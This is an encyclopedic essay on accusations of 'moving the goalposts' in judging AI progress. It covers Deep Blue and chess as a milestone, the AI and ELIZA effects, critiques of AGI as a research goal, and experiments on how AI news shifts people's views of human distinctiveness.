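# Moving goalposts in judging AI progress: benchmarks, milestones and perceived progress

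## What it means to move the goalposts for AI

People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often accuse each other of moving the goalposts, which means naming some feat as the sign of an intelligent machine and then asking for a different one once a machine has managed it. Chess is the standard example. Many people in the twentieth century thought that playing it well took intelligence, and some researchers hoped that a strong chess program would show them how thinking works. On 10 February 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue became the first machine to win a game against a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov went on to win the match 4–2. In May 1997, an upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, according to the retrospective *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018).

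That same week, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not really intelligent. They usually argued that it relied on brute force, running through huge numbers of possible moves without understanding any of them. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer put its speed at 200 million positions a second, compared with two for Kasparov.

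Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had already changed his mind about chess by 1996. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had ranked it with creative work such as composing music. Days after Deep Blue's 1996 match, he told a New York Times reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, the way one can fly without flapping wings. He did not change his view of music and literature, which he thought required a soul. In the same report, which ran in Spokane as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game Go and a tax return that gets past the auditors.

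### Targets and criteria

The word "goalposts" covers several different things. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ethicist Paolo Benanti, in *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox*, gives scores on it of 38.8% for OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and 85.7% for its successor GPT-5. A *milestone* is a single task or score that people treat as a notable step in AI progress once a system achieves it, such as beating the world chess champion.

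A milestone can serve as a *target*, which helps researchers decide what to work on next, or as a *criterion*, which someone offers as evidence that a system is intelligent or that its intelligence is general. *Moving the goalposts*, in the strict sense, means changing a criterion after a system has met it, so that meeting it no longer counts.

Chess has been treated as both a research benchmark and a test of intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, recommended it as a problem in 1950 because it was sharply defined and neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Those are good reasons to work on a problem, but they have no bearing on whether a program that solves it will be intelligent. IBM took much the same view in its public question-and-answer page on Deep Blue, which Willard McCarty (1997) copied to a mailing list of humanities scholars in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*.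 The page described chess as a "laboratory benchmark" and likened it to scheduling an airline's fleet. IBM also said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. For Hofstadter in 1979, by contrast, chess had been something close to a criterion for intelligence.

Programmers who finish with chess and take up Go are choosing a new target, which contradicts nothing they said before. Someone who offers a criterion for thinking, however, is asserting that if a machine can do a certain task, it thinks. When a machine then does the task, that person can either accept that the machine thinks or give up the criterion. Hofstadter gave up the criterion. He was entitled to, since people are often wrong about what a task requires, and a machine's success may be how they find out. But he needed a reason other than dislike of the conclusion, because otherwise no result could ever count in a machine's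 favour.

It also follows that only someone who held a criterion can move it, so some of those who dismissed Deep Blue did not move the goalposts. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, told the Times that a chess machine mattered no more than a pocket calculator, and that human intelligence required consciousness. He was repeating an old position, having already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought. IBM's denial was online by 10 May 1997, the day before the deciding game, so it cannot have been a reaction to the result.

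### Was brute force a good reason?

McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent but thought the usual argument for this was bad. He pointed out that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron, for example, has no knowledge of chess. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call this insight in a person because the right position "just occurs" to them, but the same method looks like drudgery in a computer because we can watch the program check all 10,000. McDermott used Hofstadter's image of flight to make the opposite point, saying that to deny that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because its wings don't flap.

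The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007). Chess has too many possible continuations for even Deep Blue to search them all, so both the machine and Kasparov had to discard unpromising lines. Dennett described Kasparov's brain as a "massively parallel search engine" with very good methods of pruning. Since nobody knows how that brain picks a move, he concluded, there was no evidence that it worked so differently from the machine. This conclusion is too strong, because not knowing how Kasparov chose his moves is no evidence that he chose them as Deep Blue did. Deep Blue also examined 200 million positions a second to Kasparov's two, which is at least some evidence of a difference. McDermott made the safer claim that grandmasters probably do not search as Deep Blue did, but that this difference does not settle who is intelligent.

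The brute-force story also had a factual problem. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, reported that the machine's speed had only doubled between the two matches. Herbert Simon was an AI pioneer who in 1957 had predicted a computer champion within ten years. After pruning, Deep Blue had on average four or five continuations at each move by either side, so looking one move deeper multiplied the work by four or five. Doubling the speed therefore added at most half a move of depth (log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5). Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched saw a qualitative change in its play. On this account, most of the improvement came from the chess knowledge in the program. That does not show that Deep Blue understood chess, but it does show that "it just calculates faster" was a poor description of how it won.

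McDermott himself would grant only that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent, because he thought intelligence was mainly a matter of breadth. The machine could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. This objection does not depend on how the program worked inside, and it indicates what a better candidate would have to do. Selmer Bringsjord, another AI researcher, argued in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* that the true test was the ability to create, for instance by writing fiction. That replaces one single-task criterion with another, and is open to the same dispute when a machine writes a good story.

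The philosophy of science offers a way to tell a good revision from an excuse. As the LessWrong post *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic* describes it, a good revision predicts new things that turn out to be true, while an excuse only explains away what has already gone wrong. The objection that chess skill is narrow does fairly well on this test. It implied that mastering chess would not bring other abilities, and Deep Blue gained none. Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts, by lowering the standard, and the post's main charge of shifting definitions is against believers in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's).

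### The AI effect

Observers had noticed the pattern long before Deep Blue. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her 1979 history *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to see it as "just computation". He thus attributed the dismissal to people understanding the machine, rather than to its success, as McCorduck had. McDermott's reply to the brute-force critics also applies to Brooks's version, since a complete neuroscience would disqualify people if having an explanation were enough to disqualify a machine.

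The shortest version is known as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler writes in *CV*, a page on his website, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He dates the remark to about 1970 and explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think anything a machine or an animal can do can't be intelligence.

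His memory may well be right, but there is little written evidence to support it. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations for the site Quote Investigator, posted a dated list of such sayings to a linguists' mailing list (O'Toole, 2024, *Quote*). Tesler's preferred wording first appears there in 2017, when Kasparov quoted it. People usually attribute another popular saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) dates it to the 1970s, but O'Toole found no attribution to McCarthy before October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited him with it posthumously.

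Hofstadter's wording changes the meaning of Tesler's sentence. Tesler was talking about people's idea of intelligence, while Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field and what happens to that name when research succeeds. O'Toole gives an example of this happening to a subject within AI. Early AI researchers did so well at writing programs to factor polynomials, differentiate and integrate that the subject left AI and became part of the design and analysis of algorithms. Roger Schank and Larry Hunter had this process in mind in 1985 when they wrote that an AI idea, once it becomes a useful system, "in some sense" stops being AI.

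People often confuse the two claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. But a mathematician who classifies an integration program as an algorithm need not have an opinion about whether it thinks. The two changes also do not always occur together. O'Toole suspects that the habit of dropping the name may be obsolete, and chatbots built on large language models support this. They work, sell widely and are called AI by nearly everyone, while people still argue about whether they are intelligent. Only the change in people's idea of intelligence is the AI effect as defined above. Moving the goalposts is narrower still, since it requires a criterion that somebody had set.

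### The opposite error

People can also credit a machine with too much. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing whatever the user had typed. If a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come to the session, ELIZA printed the statement back as a question. Weizenbaum was dismayed when people began to think the program understood them. The *ELIZA effect* is this tendency to credit a simple program with understanding it does not have. Hofstadter, who also wrote about this error, gave the example of a cash machine that displays THANK YOU, which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

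It is uncertain how many of ELIZA's users were really fooled. Much of the story comes from Weizenbaum's own recollections, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would have exposed the program. She thought they wanted to keep the illusion going, which is closer to play than to false belief.

The Deep Blue match drew this reaction too. Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, told the Times in 1996 that tactics were turning into strategy somewhere inside the machine, and that this was the beginning of intelligence: "You can feel it. You can smell it." Searle answered that he could say the same of his pocket calculator. In the same report, a decade of gains by computers had persuaded Hofstadter to think less of chess, while Friedel had come to think more of the computer. Neither man's impression is much evidence of what the machine could do.

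The error can give people an honest reason to move the goalposts. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to say which is which. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges. As Benanti recounts, the program posed as a foreign teenager, and the judges made allowances for that. A test in which people decide whether they are talking to a mind partly measures how readily people see minds, so someone who trusted the test until 2014 and then asked for a stricter one would have had good grounds.

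### The complaint today

The accusation is still common. In November 2025, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had decisively passed the Turing test that year and that this "barely made the news". A friend had suggested to him that if current systems were taken back to 1995, most people would judge them at least humanlike. Béchard largely agrees but thinks something is still missing.

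Béchard fairly describes the public mood, but his description is weaker evidence that anyone has moved a criterion, because he names nobody who once accepted the Turing test as sufficient and later stopped accepting it. The "we" in his title includes both the people who set the tests and the people who dismiss the results, and these may be different people. If people who believed in a test fall silent after a machine passes it, while people who never believed in it keep objecting, opinion as a whole will seem to have shifted even though no individual has changed position.

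Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a sharper version of this complaint in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. They argued that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They criticised hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do, and called holding such a hypothesis "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Unlike a complaint about "us", this one can be checked against a particular critic's past predictions, and a critic can answer it by saying beforehand which result would count.

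## How researchers chose the milestones they were later judged by

AI researchers themselves did much to make chess a test of machine thinking, although complaints about critics moving the goalposts assume that the critics set them. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) gave a reason for choosing the game besides the practical ones. Most people think that skilful chess takes thinking, so a successful program would force them either to admit that a machine can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Writing 47 years before Deep Blue won its match, Shannon expected some people to respond by moving the goalposts, and he did not say that they would be wrong.

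Eight years later Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the bolder claim that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, credits the line to a 1973 article, but it was already in their 1958 paper on chess programs. Although "would seem to" softens the claim a little, it is still a criterion, set by three people who were building such a machine.

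The claim also had a condition. Ensmenger reports that Newell and Simon wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, and valued computer chess only as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Someone who held their whole view could therefore have dismissed Deep Blue in 1997 without changing their position.

The belief that chess takes intelligence is older than AI research. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that appeared to play strong chess but had a human player hidden inside. It toured for 84 years. The Computer History Museum places the AI pioneers in the same tradition of treating chess as a marker of intelligence. The pioneers added a research programme, which turned a common opinion about clever people into a milestone for machines.

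### The fruit fly

The best-known defence of this choice compares chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists used to work out much of their science. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credited the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Kronrod's institute in Moscow played Stanford in a chess match by telegraph in the mid-1960s, and the institute's physicists resented the computer time spent on it. According to Ensmenger, their complaints eventually led to Kronrod losing his post.

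McCarthy explained the idea with an imaginary exchange set in 1910. Someone asks the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan why he doesn't study elephants, which are far more useful than flies. Morgan answers that a generation of flies takes two weeks, that thousands fit in a bottle and that they cost little to feed. He is not trying to breed better flies. On this view, chess is likewise only a subject for experiments, chosen because they are easy to run, and a program's win proves nothing in itself.

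But McCarthy also used chess as evidence. In the same talk, he told philosophers who thought machine intelligence impossible in principle to consider how steadily chess programs had improved. The best program had just beaten a grandmaster for the first time. Because he presented chess both as a convenient thing to study and as a reason for doubters to change their minds, listeners could have come away with either idea of what a victory over the world champion would mean.

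### What chess did to the field

Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess had consequences nobody intended. Checkers, Nim and Go also had clear rules, but chess had other advantages. Thousands of games had been recorded in a standard notation that a computer could read, a rating system measured playing strength numerically, and programs could enter tournaments. Many early programmers played chess, partly because employers looked for chess players when hiring. Researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable way to show that their programs were improving from year to year, and visible progress was valuable when governments were cutting AI budgets in the 1970s.

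The tournaments also favoured one method. No computer can play chess by working out every possible game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives 30 × 30, or about 10³, possibilities. A game with 40 moves by each side then has about (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ continuations. A machine that examined a million of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

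A program therefore searches only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then chooses its move as if the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. This procedure is called *minimax* because one side tries to maximise the score and the other to minimise it.

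Shannon described two types of chess program. Type A programs examine every move to a fixed depth, while Type B programs pick out promising moves and examine those more deeply, as strong human players do. He preferred Type B and expected Type A to be slow and weak. But Type A programs turned out to be easy to write and hard to break, and they got stronger as computers got faster. After one won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost entirely gave up Type B.

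In Ensmenger's account, this is how researchers stopped using chess to learn how people think, as Newell and Simon had wanted to, and began trying to win. In *AI as Sport*, a review published weeks after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) compared the result to what genetics would be if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He thought the field had neglected how human players divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact. On a board 8 squares by 32, he thought, people would play almost as well as usual, but the programs of the day would have far too many moves to search.

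Ensmenger is convincing about computer chess but less so about AI as a whole. He writes that deep search came to dominate the field's approach in the middle of the twentieth century. Yet the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI researchers lost interest in chess from the 1970s, just as deep-search programs became dominant. Much of the money in the 1980s went to expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. If most researchers had lost interest in chess, it cannot have been guiding their work. Chess may have influenced what the public expected of AI more than it influenced what most researchers did.

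### The complaint, premise by premise

Researchers who say that critics move the goalposts are making roughly this argument:

1. Critics named a task and said that a machine which did it would be intelligent.
2. A machine did the task.
3. The same critics then denied that it counted.
4. So the critics are holding machines to an unfair standard.

Before a machine beat the world chess champion, Newell, Shaw and Simon had publicly tied chess to the core of the intellect, and they were AI researchers rather than critics of AI.

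The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most prominent critic of the time, and his case shows how the roles of researcher and critic got confused. In a 1965 attack on AI, he mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a strong new program from MIT. Dreyfus, who had never claimed to be a good player, lost. As Ensmenger recounts, a newsletter for AI researchers announced the result with a headline that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". But Dreyfus had said that existing programs were much worse than their makers claimed, not that a program able to beat him would be intelligent.

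The two statements are easy to confuse. "This machine can't even play chess" implies that an intelligent machine must be able to play chess, while "If it plays chess, it is intelligent" implies that playing chess is enough. Someone can believe the first and reject the second, just as someone can hold that a doctor must know anatomy without holding that everyone who knows anatomy is a doctor. When a machine wins at chess, such a critic loses an argument but isn't committed to calling the machine intelligent.

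The claim that the people who set the test later withdrew it is also hard to support. Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest case, but he openly gave up chess as a sign of thought more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. Ensmenger wrongly presents Hofstadter's remark as a response to Kasparov's 1997 defeat.

McCarthy was already criticizing computer chess in 1989, eight years before he complained of fast fruit flies. In the same talk in which he held up chess to philosophers, he said that computer chess had failed as a *Drosophila*, and he blamed "sportsmen and businessmen" who did not publish how their programs worked. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) proposed new kinds of competition that would be more useful to science. His later proposal for tournaments with strict limits on computation continued that effort.

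McDermott's mistake was instead about timing. After Kasparov won in 1996, McDermott told his introductory AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, and he admitted a year later that he had been wrong. A person can misjudge how soon a machine will do something without having said what the achievement would mean.

A weaker version of the complaint survives all this. If a critic treats a machine's failure at chess as evidence against machine intelligence, then success has to count as at least some evidence for it. This follows from the rules of probability. Write I for the claim that the machine is intelligent and X for its playing chess well. Then

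P(I) = P(I | X) × P(X) + P(I | not X) × P(not X).

The critic's present estimate, P(I), is thus a weighted average of the estimates the critic would hold after a success and after a failure. If one of those is lower than the present estimate, the other must be higher. Suppose a critic puts I at 20%, is 90% sure that the machine will fail, and would lower the estimate to 19% if it did. The critic should then raise the estimate to 29% if the machine succeeds, because 0.1 × 29% + 0.9 × 19% = 20%. For the same drop after a failure, a critic who was surer of failure should raise the estimate more after a success.

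So anyone who mocked chess programs for losing but dismissed their wins was being unfair, even if they never called chess a proof of intelligence, because they counted only the failures. Counting the wins too would not have required them to say that Deep Blue could think, since raising the probability of that claim from 20% to 29% still leaves it more likely false than true.

### How a crowd can move when nobody in it does

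Much of the impression that critics keep changing their demands may come from listening to them as a group. Suppose 100 doubters each have one fixed requirement for calling a machine intelligent. Thirty require championship chess, 30 require good translation, and 40 require an original scientific discovery. A journalist who interviews them at first hears about all three. Once a machine wins at chess, the 30 who asked for chess are satisfied and stop giving interviews about what machines cannot do. The journalist now hears only about translation and discovery, and reports that the doubters have dropped chess and raised their standards.

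In this example nobody raised their requirements, and 30 people kept their word. The number of doubters falls from 100 to 70 and later to 40 if people stick to their requirements, but stays at 100 if they invent new ones as they go. To show that goalposts had moved, a researcher would have to count the doubters over time or, better, follow the same people.

A single person with a long list of requirements can also seem to move the goalposts. Someone may think that an intelligent machine would have to play chess, hold a conversation and learn a new trade, but each time mention only the one that seems closest. This sounds like retreat, even though the list never changed. People who really are adding items can claim to be doing the same thing, unless they wrote their list down first. Shannon wrote one down in 1950, when he hoped that chess would be a "wedge" for harder problems, among them translating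 languages, orchestrating a melody and logical deduction. A person who asked for those things after 1997 was not necessarily making up new demands.

AI researchers do not all judge a milestone the same way. In 1958, Simon and his colleagues wrote that chess lay at the core of the intellect. In 1997, McCarthy compared work on computer chess to breeding fast fruit flies. A critic who attributed both views to the field as a whole might well accuse it of moving its own goalposts.

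### Solved problems leave the field

Pamela McCorduck, the AI historian quoted earlier, described a related difficulty as an "odd paradox". When an AI program worked, people in the business or science where it was useful adopted it as an ordinary tool, which left AI researchers with the problems that nobody could yet solve. By this account, a field can succeed repeatedly and still seem at any given moment to be failing.

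In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, Hernández-Orallo (2016) suggests why a task often stops counting as an AI problem once a system can do it. Most AI research follows Marvin Minsky's definition of the field as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers then build a system that succeeds at one such task without being intelligent in any broad sense. Under Minsky's definition, the task should still count. Chess, for example, should still qualify because people still need intelligence to play it. But researchers and their audience stop counting the task because they had hoped for more than the definition requires.

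Critics are only partly responsible for this, because researchers themselves decide what to work on next. Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, began a paper by observing that programs now played many board games as well as the most expert humans or better. Because human players also learn, plan and combine several kinds of knowledge, Epstein set the AI community three new challenge problems. A sceptic could have made the same argument, that the machine has done it but people can do something more. McCarthy recommended Go as another *Drosophila* as early as 1989, when he put the best chess programs three levels below the world champion and the best Go programs about twenty below the Go champion.

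Psychologists have studied this behaviour in individuals. In research on *level of aspiration*, an experimenter gives someone a task with graded difficulty, such as throwing rings onto a peg, and asks before each attempt what result they are aiming for. Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed this work in 1944 and found that people usually raised their goal after reaching it and tended to lower it after falling short. Whether people felt successful depended more on how the result compared with their goal than on the result itself.

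According to Lewin and his colleagues, people choose a goal by weighting the value of success and the unpleasantness of failure by how likely each is. Success at a harder goal is more attractive but less likely. This can lead people to choose harder goals after they succeed. Suppose, ignoring failure, that success is worth 1 on an easy task, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one. Someone who puts the chances of success at 90%, 50% and 10% gets weighted values of 0.9, 1.5 and 0.5, and chooses the medium task. If some success then raises those estimates to 100%, 90% and 60%, the weighted values become 1.0, 2.7 and 3.0. The person now chooses the hard task, even though the value of success on each task has not changed.

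This fits researchers who leave chess for Go, but it fits their critics much less well, because the people in these experiments set goals that they themselves have to reach. Someone who raises their own target, like a ring-thrower who moves back a step, is not claiming that the earlier attempts failed. The experiments also concern individuals over a few minutes, while a research field has funders, students and rivals to consider, so the comparison shows only that raising one's goals after success is normal.

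The other half of the finding, that people tend to lower their goals after failure, also has a parallel in AI. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, accused AI researchers of moving the goalposts in their own favour. Early researchers on machine translation measured how far a system fell short of 100% accuracy. One of their tests was to translate a sentence from English into Russian and back again. When the main use became reading foreign web pages, Darwiche wrote, people began in effect to measure how far a system had got above 0%, since any rough idea of the page was welcome. He called this change an "enabling and positive development", but objected to describing success on the easier task as success on the original one.

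Researchers can also make a task easier without changing its name. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes a system's average score over a class of problems from its score on the problem it does best. If a system scores 0.9 on one of three equally common problems and 0.3 on each of the other two, its average is 0.5. Teams often choose the problems on which they test their own methods. A team that happens to choose the first problem will report 0.9, and readers may take that as the average.

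Researchers do drop tasks once they are solved, as the complaint says, but usually innocently. This moves the goalposts only if the researcher had earlier presented the task as a sign of intelligence, to win attention or money, and later says it was only an exercise.

### The first-step fallacy

Critics can argue that reaching a milestone is not necessarily progress towards AI, whoever chose it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) calls the mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a term that Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that all work on computer intelligence has moved along a single path that ends in AI, so that even the most trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing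 on the moon.

The monkey is a good illustration because its results do improve. Each taller tree sets a new record for height, and a graph of the records would slope upwards towards the moon, but it would not show that trees stop at about a hundred metres and that going further takes a different method. A steadily rising chess rating could be misleading in the same way. If so, critics who are unimpressed when a machine completes the next task are not breaking any agreement, because they never accepted that the tasks were successive steps towards one goal.

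Early researchers did make the assumption that Dreyfus attacked. In a 1958 paper quoted in *The Logic Theorist and its children*, Simon and Newell wrote that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected that, in a "visible future", these machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. One of the main reasons for their confidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic.

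The researchers' best answer is that some first steps do lead to further progress, and that one can check by asking what carries over to other tasks. Shannon's "wedge" was a prediction that work on chess would carry over in this way. The record for chess is mixed. Ensmenger finds that minimax search was of little use outside games. It was more useful within them. Darwiche points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined neural networks with minimax, position scoring and learning from self-play, techniques that AI researchers had been developing for at least fifty years. The *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), held at a major AI conference, had argued that chess would stay useful "regardless of the strength of the current programs", in part because hardly anyone had tried machine learning on it. The panel had a point, since AlphaZero later taught itself chess by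 playing against itself, and Kasparov cited it as proof that the game was still a "laboratory of cognition".

Going from chess to Go is still a small step, however. The systems that now translate, converse and write programs came mainly from training neural networks on huge amounts of text, and work on tournament chess contributed little to them. The monkey comparison therefore fits Deep Blue fairly well.

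The charge of a first-step fallacy holds up badly for GPT-3, another of Mitchell's examples. She lists Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as systems that people wrongly hailed as steps towards general intelligence. GPT-3's successors are larger and better-trained models of the same basic kind, and they can do a far wider range of work, so the people who called it a step were right. They could also have pointed out at the time that GPT-3 could attempt many tasks nobody had designed it for, while Deep Blue could only play chess. The charge is strong when a system has succeeded at a single task, but much weaker when a system is improving at many tasks at once.

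Dreyfus thought that common sense was what separated AI programs from human intelligence. He may have been right about the programs he knew. But as a criterion for progress, common sense has the opposite fault from chess, because it is so vague that a critic who never specifies a test for it can keep saying machines lack it, whatever they do.

### Top scores and the goal of AGI

Researchers now have a much larger goal than chess, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some of them think it is a bad one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is too disputed an idea to guide a field. They say people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning, and so never discuss what they want to build. The vagueness also makes weak science easier, because a team that has not said precisely what it is testing can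 look at its results first and then decide which claim they support. This is the reverse of moving the goalposts after a success, since the team sets its standard to fit results it already has.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term *goal lottery* for cases where "incentives, circumstances, or luck", rather than merit, decide what researchers pursue. Their main example is the chase for top scores on popular benchmarks. A record score brings reputation and money, but it is often a poor guide to how a system will perform in use, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their systems to the test. Even benchmarks meant to correct this problem can add to it. The researchers are wary of ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, because it too became a contest for the highest score, with heavy press attention.

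Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more kinds of people help choose them. Some researchers have tried to keep AGI as the field's goal and define it better, for instance by proposing levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might avoid some of the traps, but argue that a single grand goal still crowds out others and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully they are defined. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

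That suggestion fits poorly with their own advice, because it is even less specific than AGI. They also offer little direct evidence that talk of AGI makes research worse. They show that bad habits exist and argue that the term aggravates them, but do not compare research that aims for AGI with research that does not.

Computer chess is a partial comparison that supports only some of their advice. Beating the world champion was a very specific goal, and from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 to the first program to do it. Despite having such a specific goal, programmers pursued the top score and dropped the methods that might have taught them more about thinking. Having several goals might have prevented this. McCarthy wanted roughly that when he proposed tournaments that would reward a program for playing well with very little computing power.

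## Why people redefine human abilities after a machine succeeds

Critics as a group can seem to raise their demands even when no individual critic has changed their mind. Experimenters can rule this out by randomly assigning people to read about either advances in AI or something else. The two groups start out alike on average, so any sizeable difference in their later answers comes from what they read. Psychologists have run several such experiments, mostly on people's idea of what makes us human, and the results are mixed.

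### The Stanford experiments

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known series of studies on this question. They began discussing the subject at Stanford when AlphaGo was beating the world's top Go players. As Simmons (2023) recounts in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, they noticed that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and soon turned to what the program could not do. Santoro and Monin drew on *social identity theory*, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and by how those groups differ from others. If people had begun to see AI as a rival group, they might respond to its successes by changing their idea of what it means to be human.

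*The AI Effect* (2023) covers five studies with 5,111 participants. The researchers first listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI: logic, language, memory, communication, computation, following rules, forecasting, recognising faces, and sensing sound and temperature. They thought the other ten were distinctively human: love, happiness, desires, beliefs, humour, morality, spirituality, culture, relationships and a personality. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones. The division therefore reflects what the public believed about AI at the time, which may differ from what AI could do.

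In the main test, about 400 people read an article about an "Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. They did not rate the shared attributes as less essential, although Santoro and Monin had predicted that they would.

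The remaining studies dealt with other explanations. One tested whether the effect came from thinking of a non-human thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes gained importance every time.

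Santoro and Monin named their finding after the AI effect, but it differs because their participants valued logic and language as much as before and gave more weight to other attributes. This can also make a machine seem less human. Suppose someone judges how close a machine comes to being human by adding up the ratings of the attributes it has. If shared and distinctive attributes both have an average rating of 5, a machine with all of the shared ones and none of the distinctive ones gets half the total. If the average for the distinctive ones rises to 6, the machine's share falls to 5 ÷ 11, or about 45%, although its abilities and the ratings of the shared attributes haven't changed.

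The studies measure only what people think is essential to being human, not what they count as intelligence or how fast they think AI is improving. Most people would agree that love is part of being human, but few would include it in an intelligence test. To show that people move the goalposts, researchers would also need evidence that people use their idea of humanity as their standard for intelligence, and that they withdraw particular tests after a machine passes them. Santoro and Monin's participants had not named any criterion beforehand, so their answers could not show whether they would change one.

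Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to name a task that would convince them a machine was intelligent, telling a random half of them that a machine had just done it, and then asking everyone whether the task would still convince them. Some people in both groups would change their answers, as people do when asked twice. If those told of the success changed their minds about the task more often, the difference would measure how much the news had changed their standard for intelligence.

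### A conflicting result

Earlier work gives some support to the finding that people put more weight on attributes that machines lack. *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020) started from the defeat of a human Go champion, which people saw as a threat to human rationality. When researchers prompted participants to compare humans with machines, the participants placed more value on other attributes, such as emotional responsiveness.

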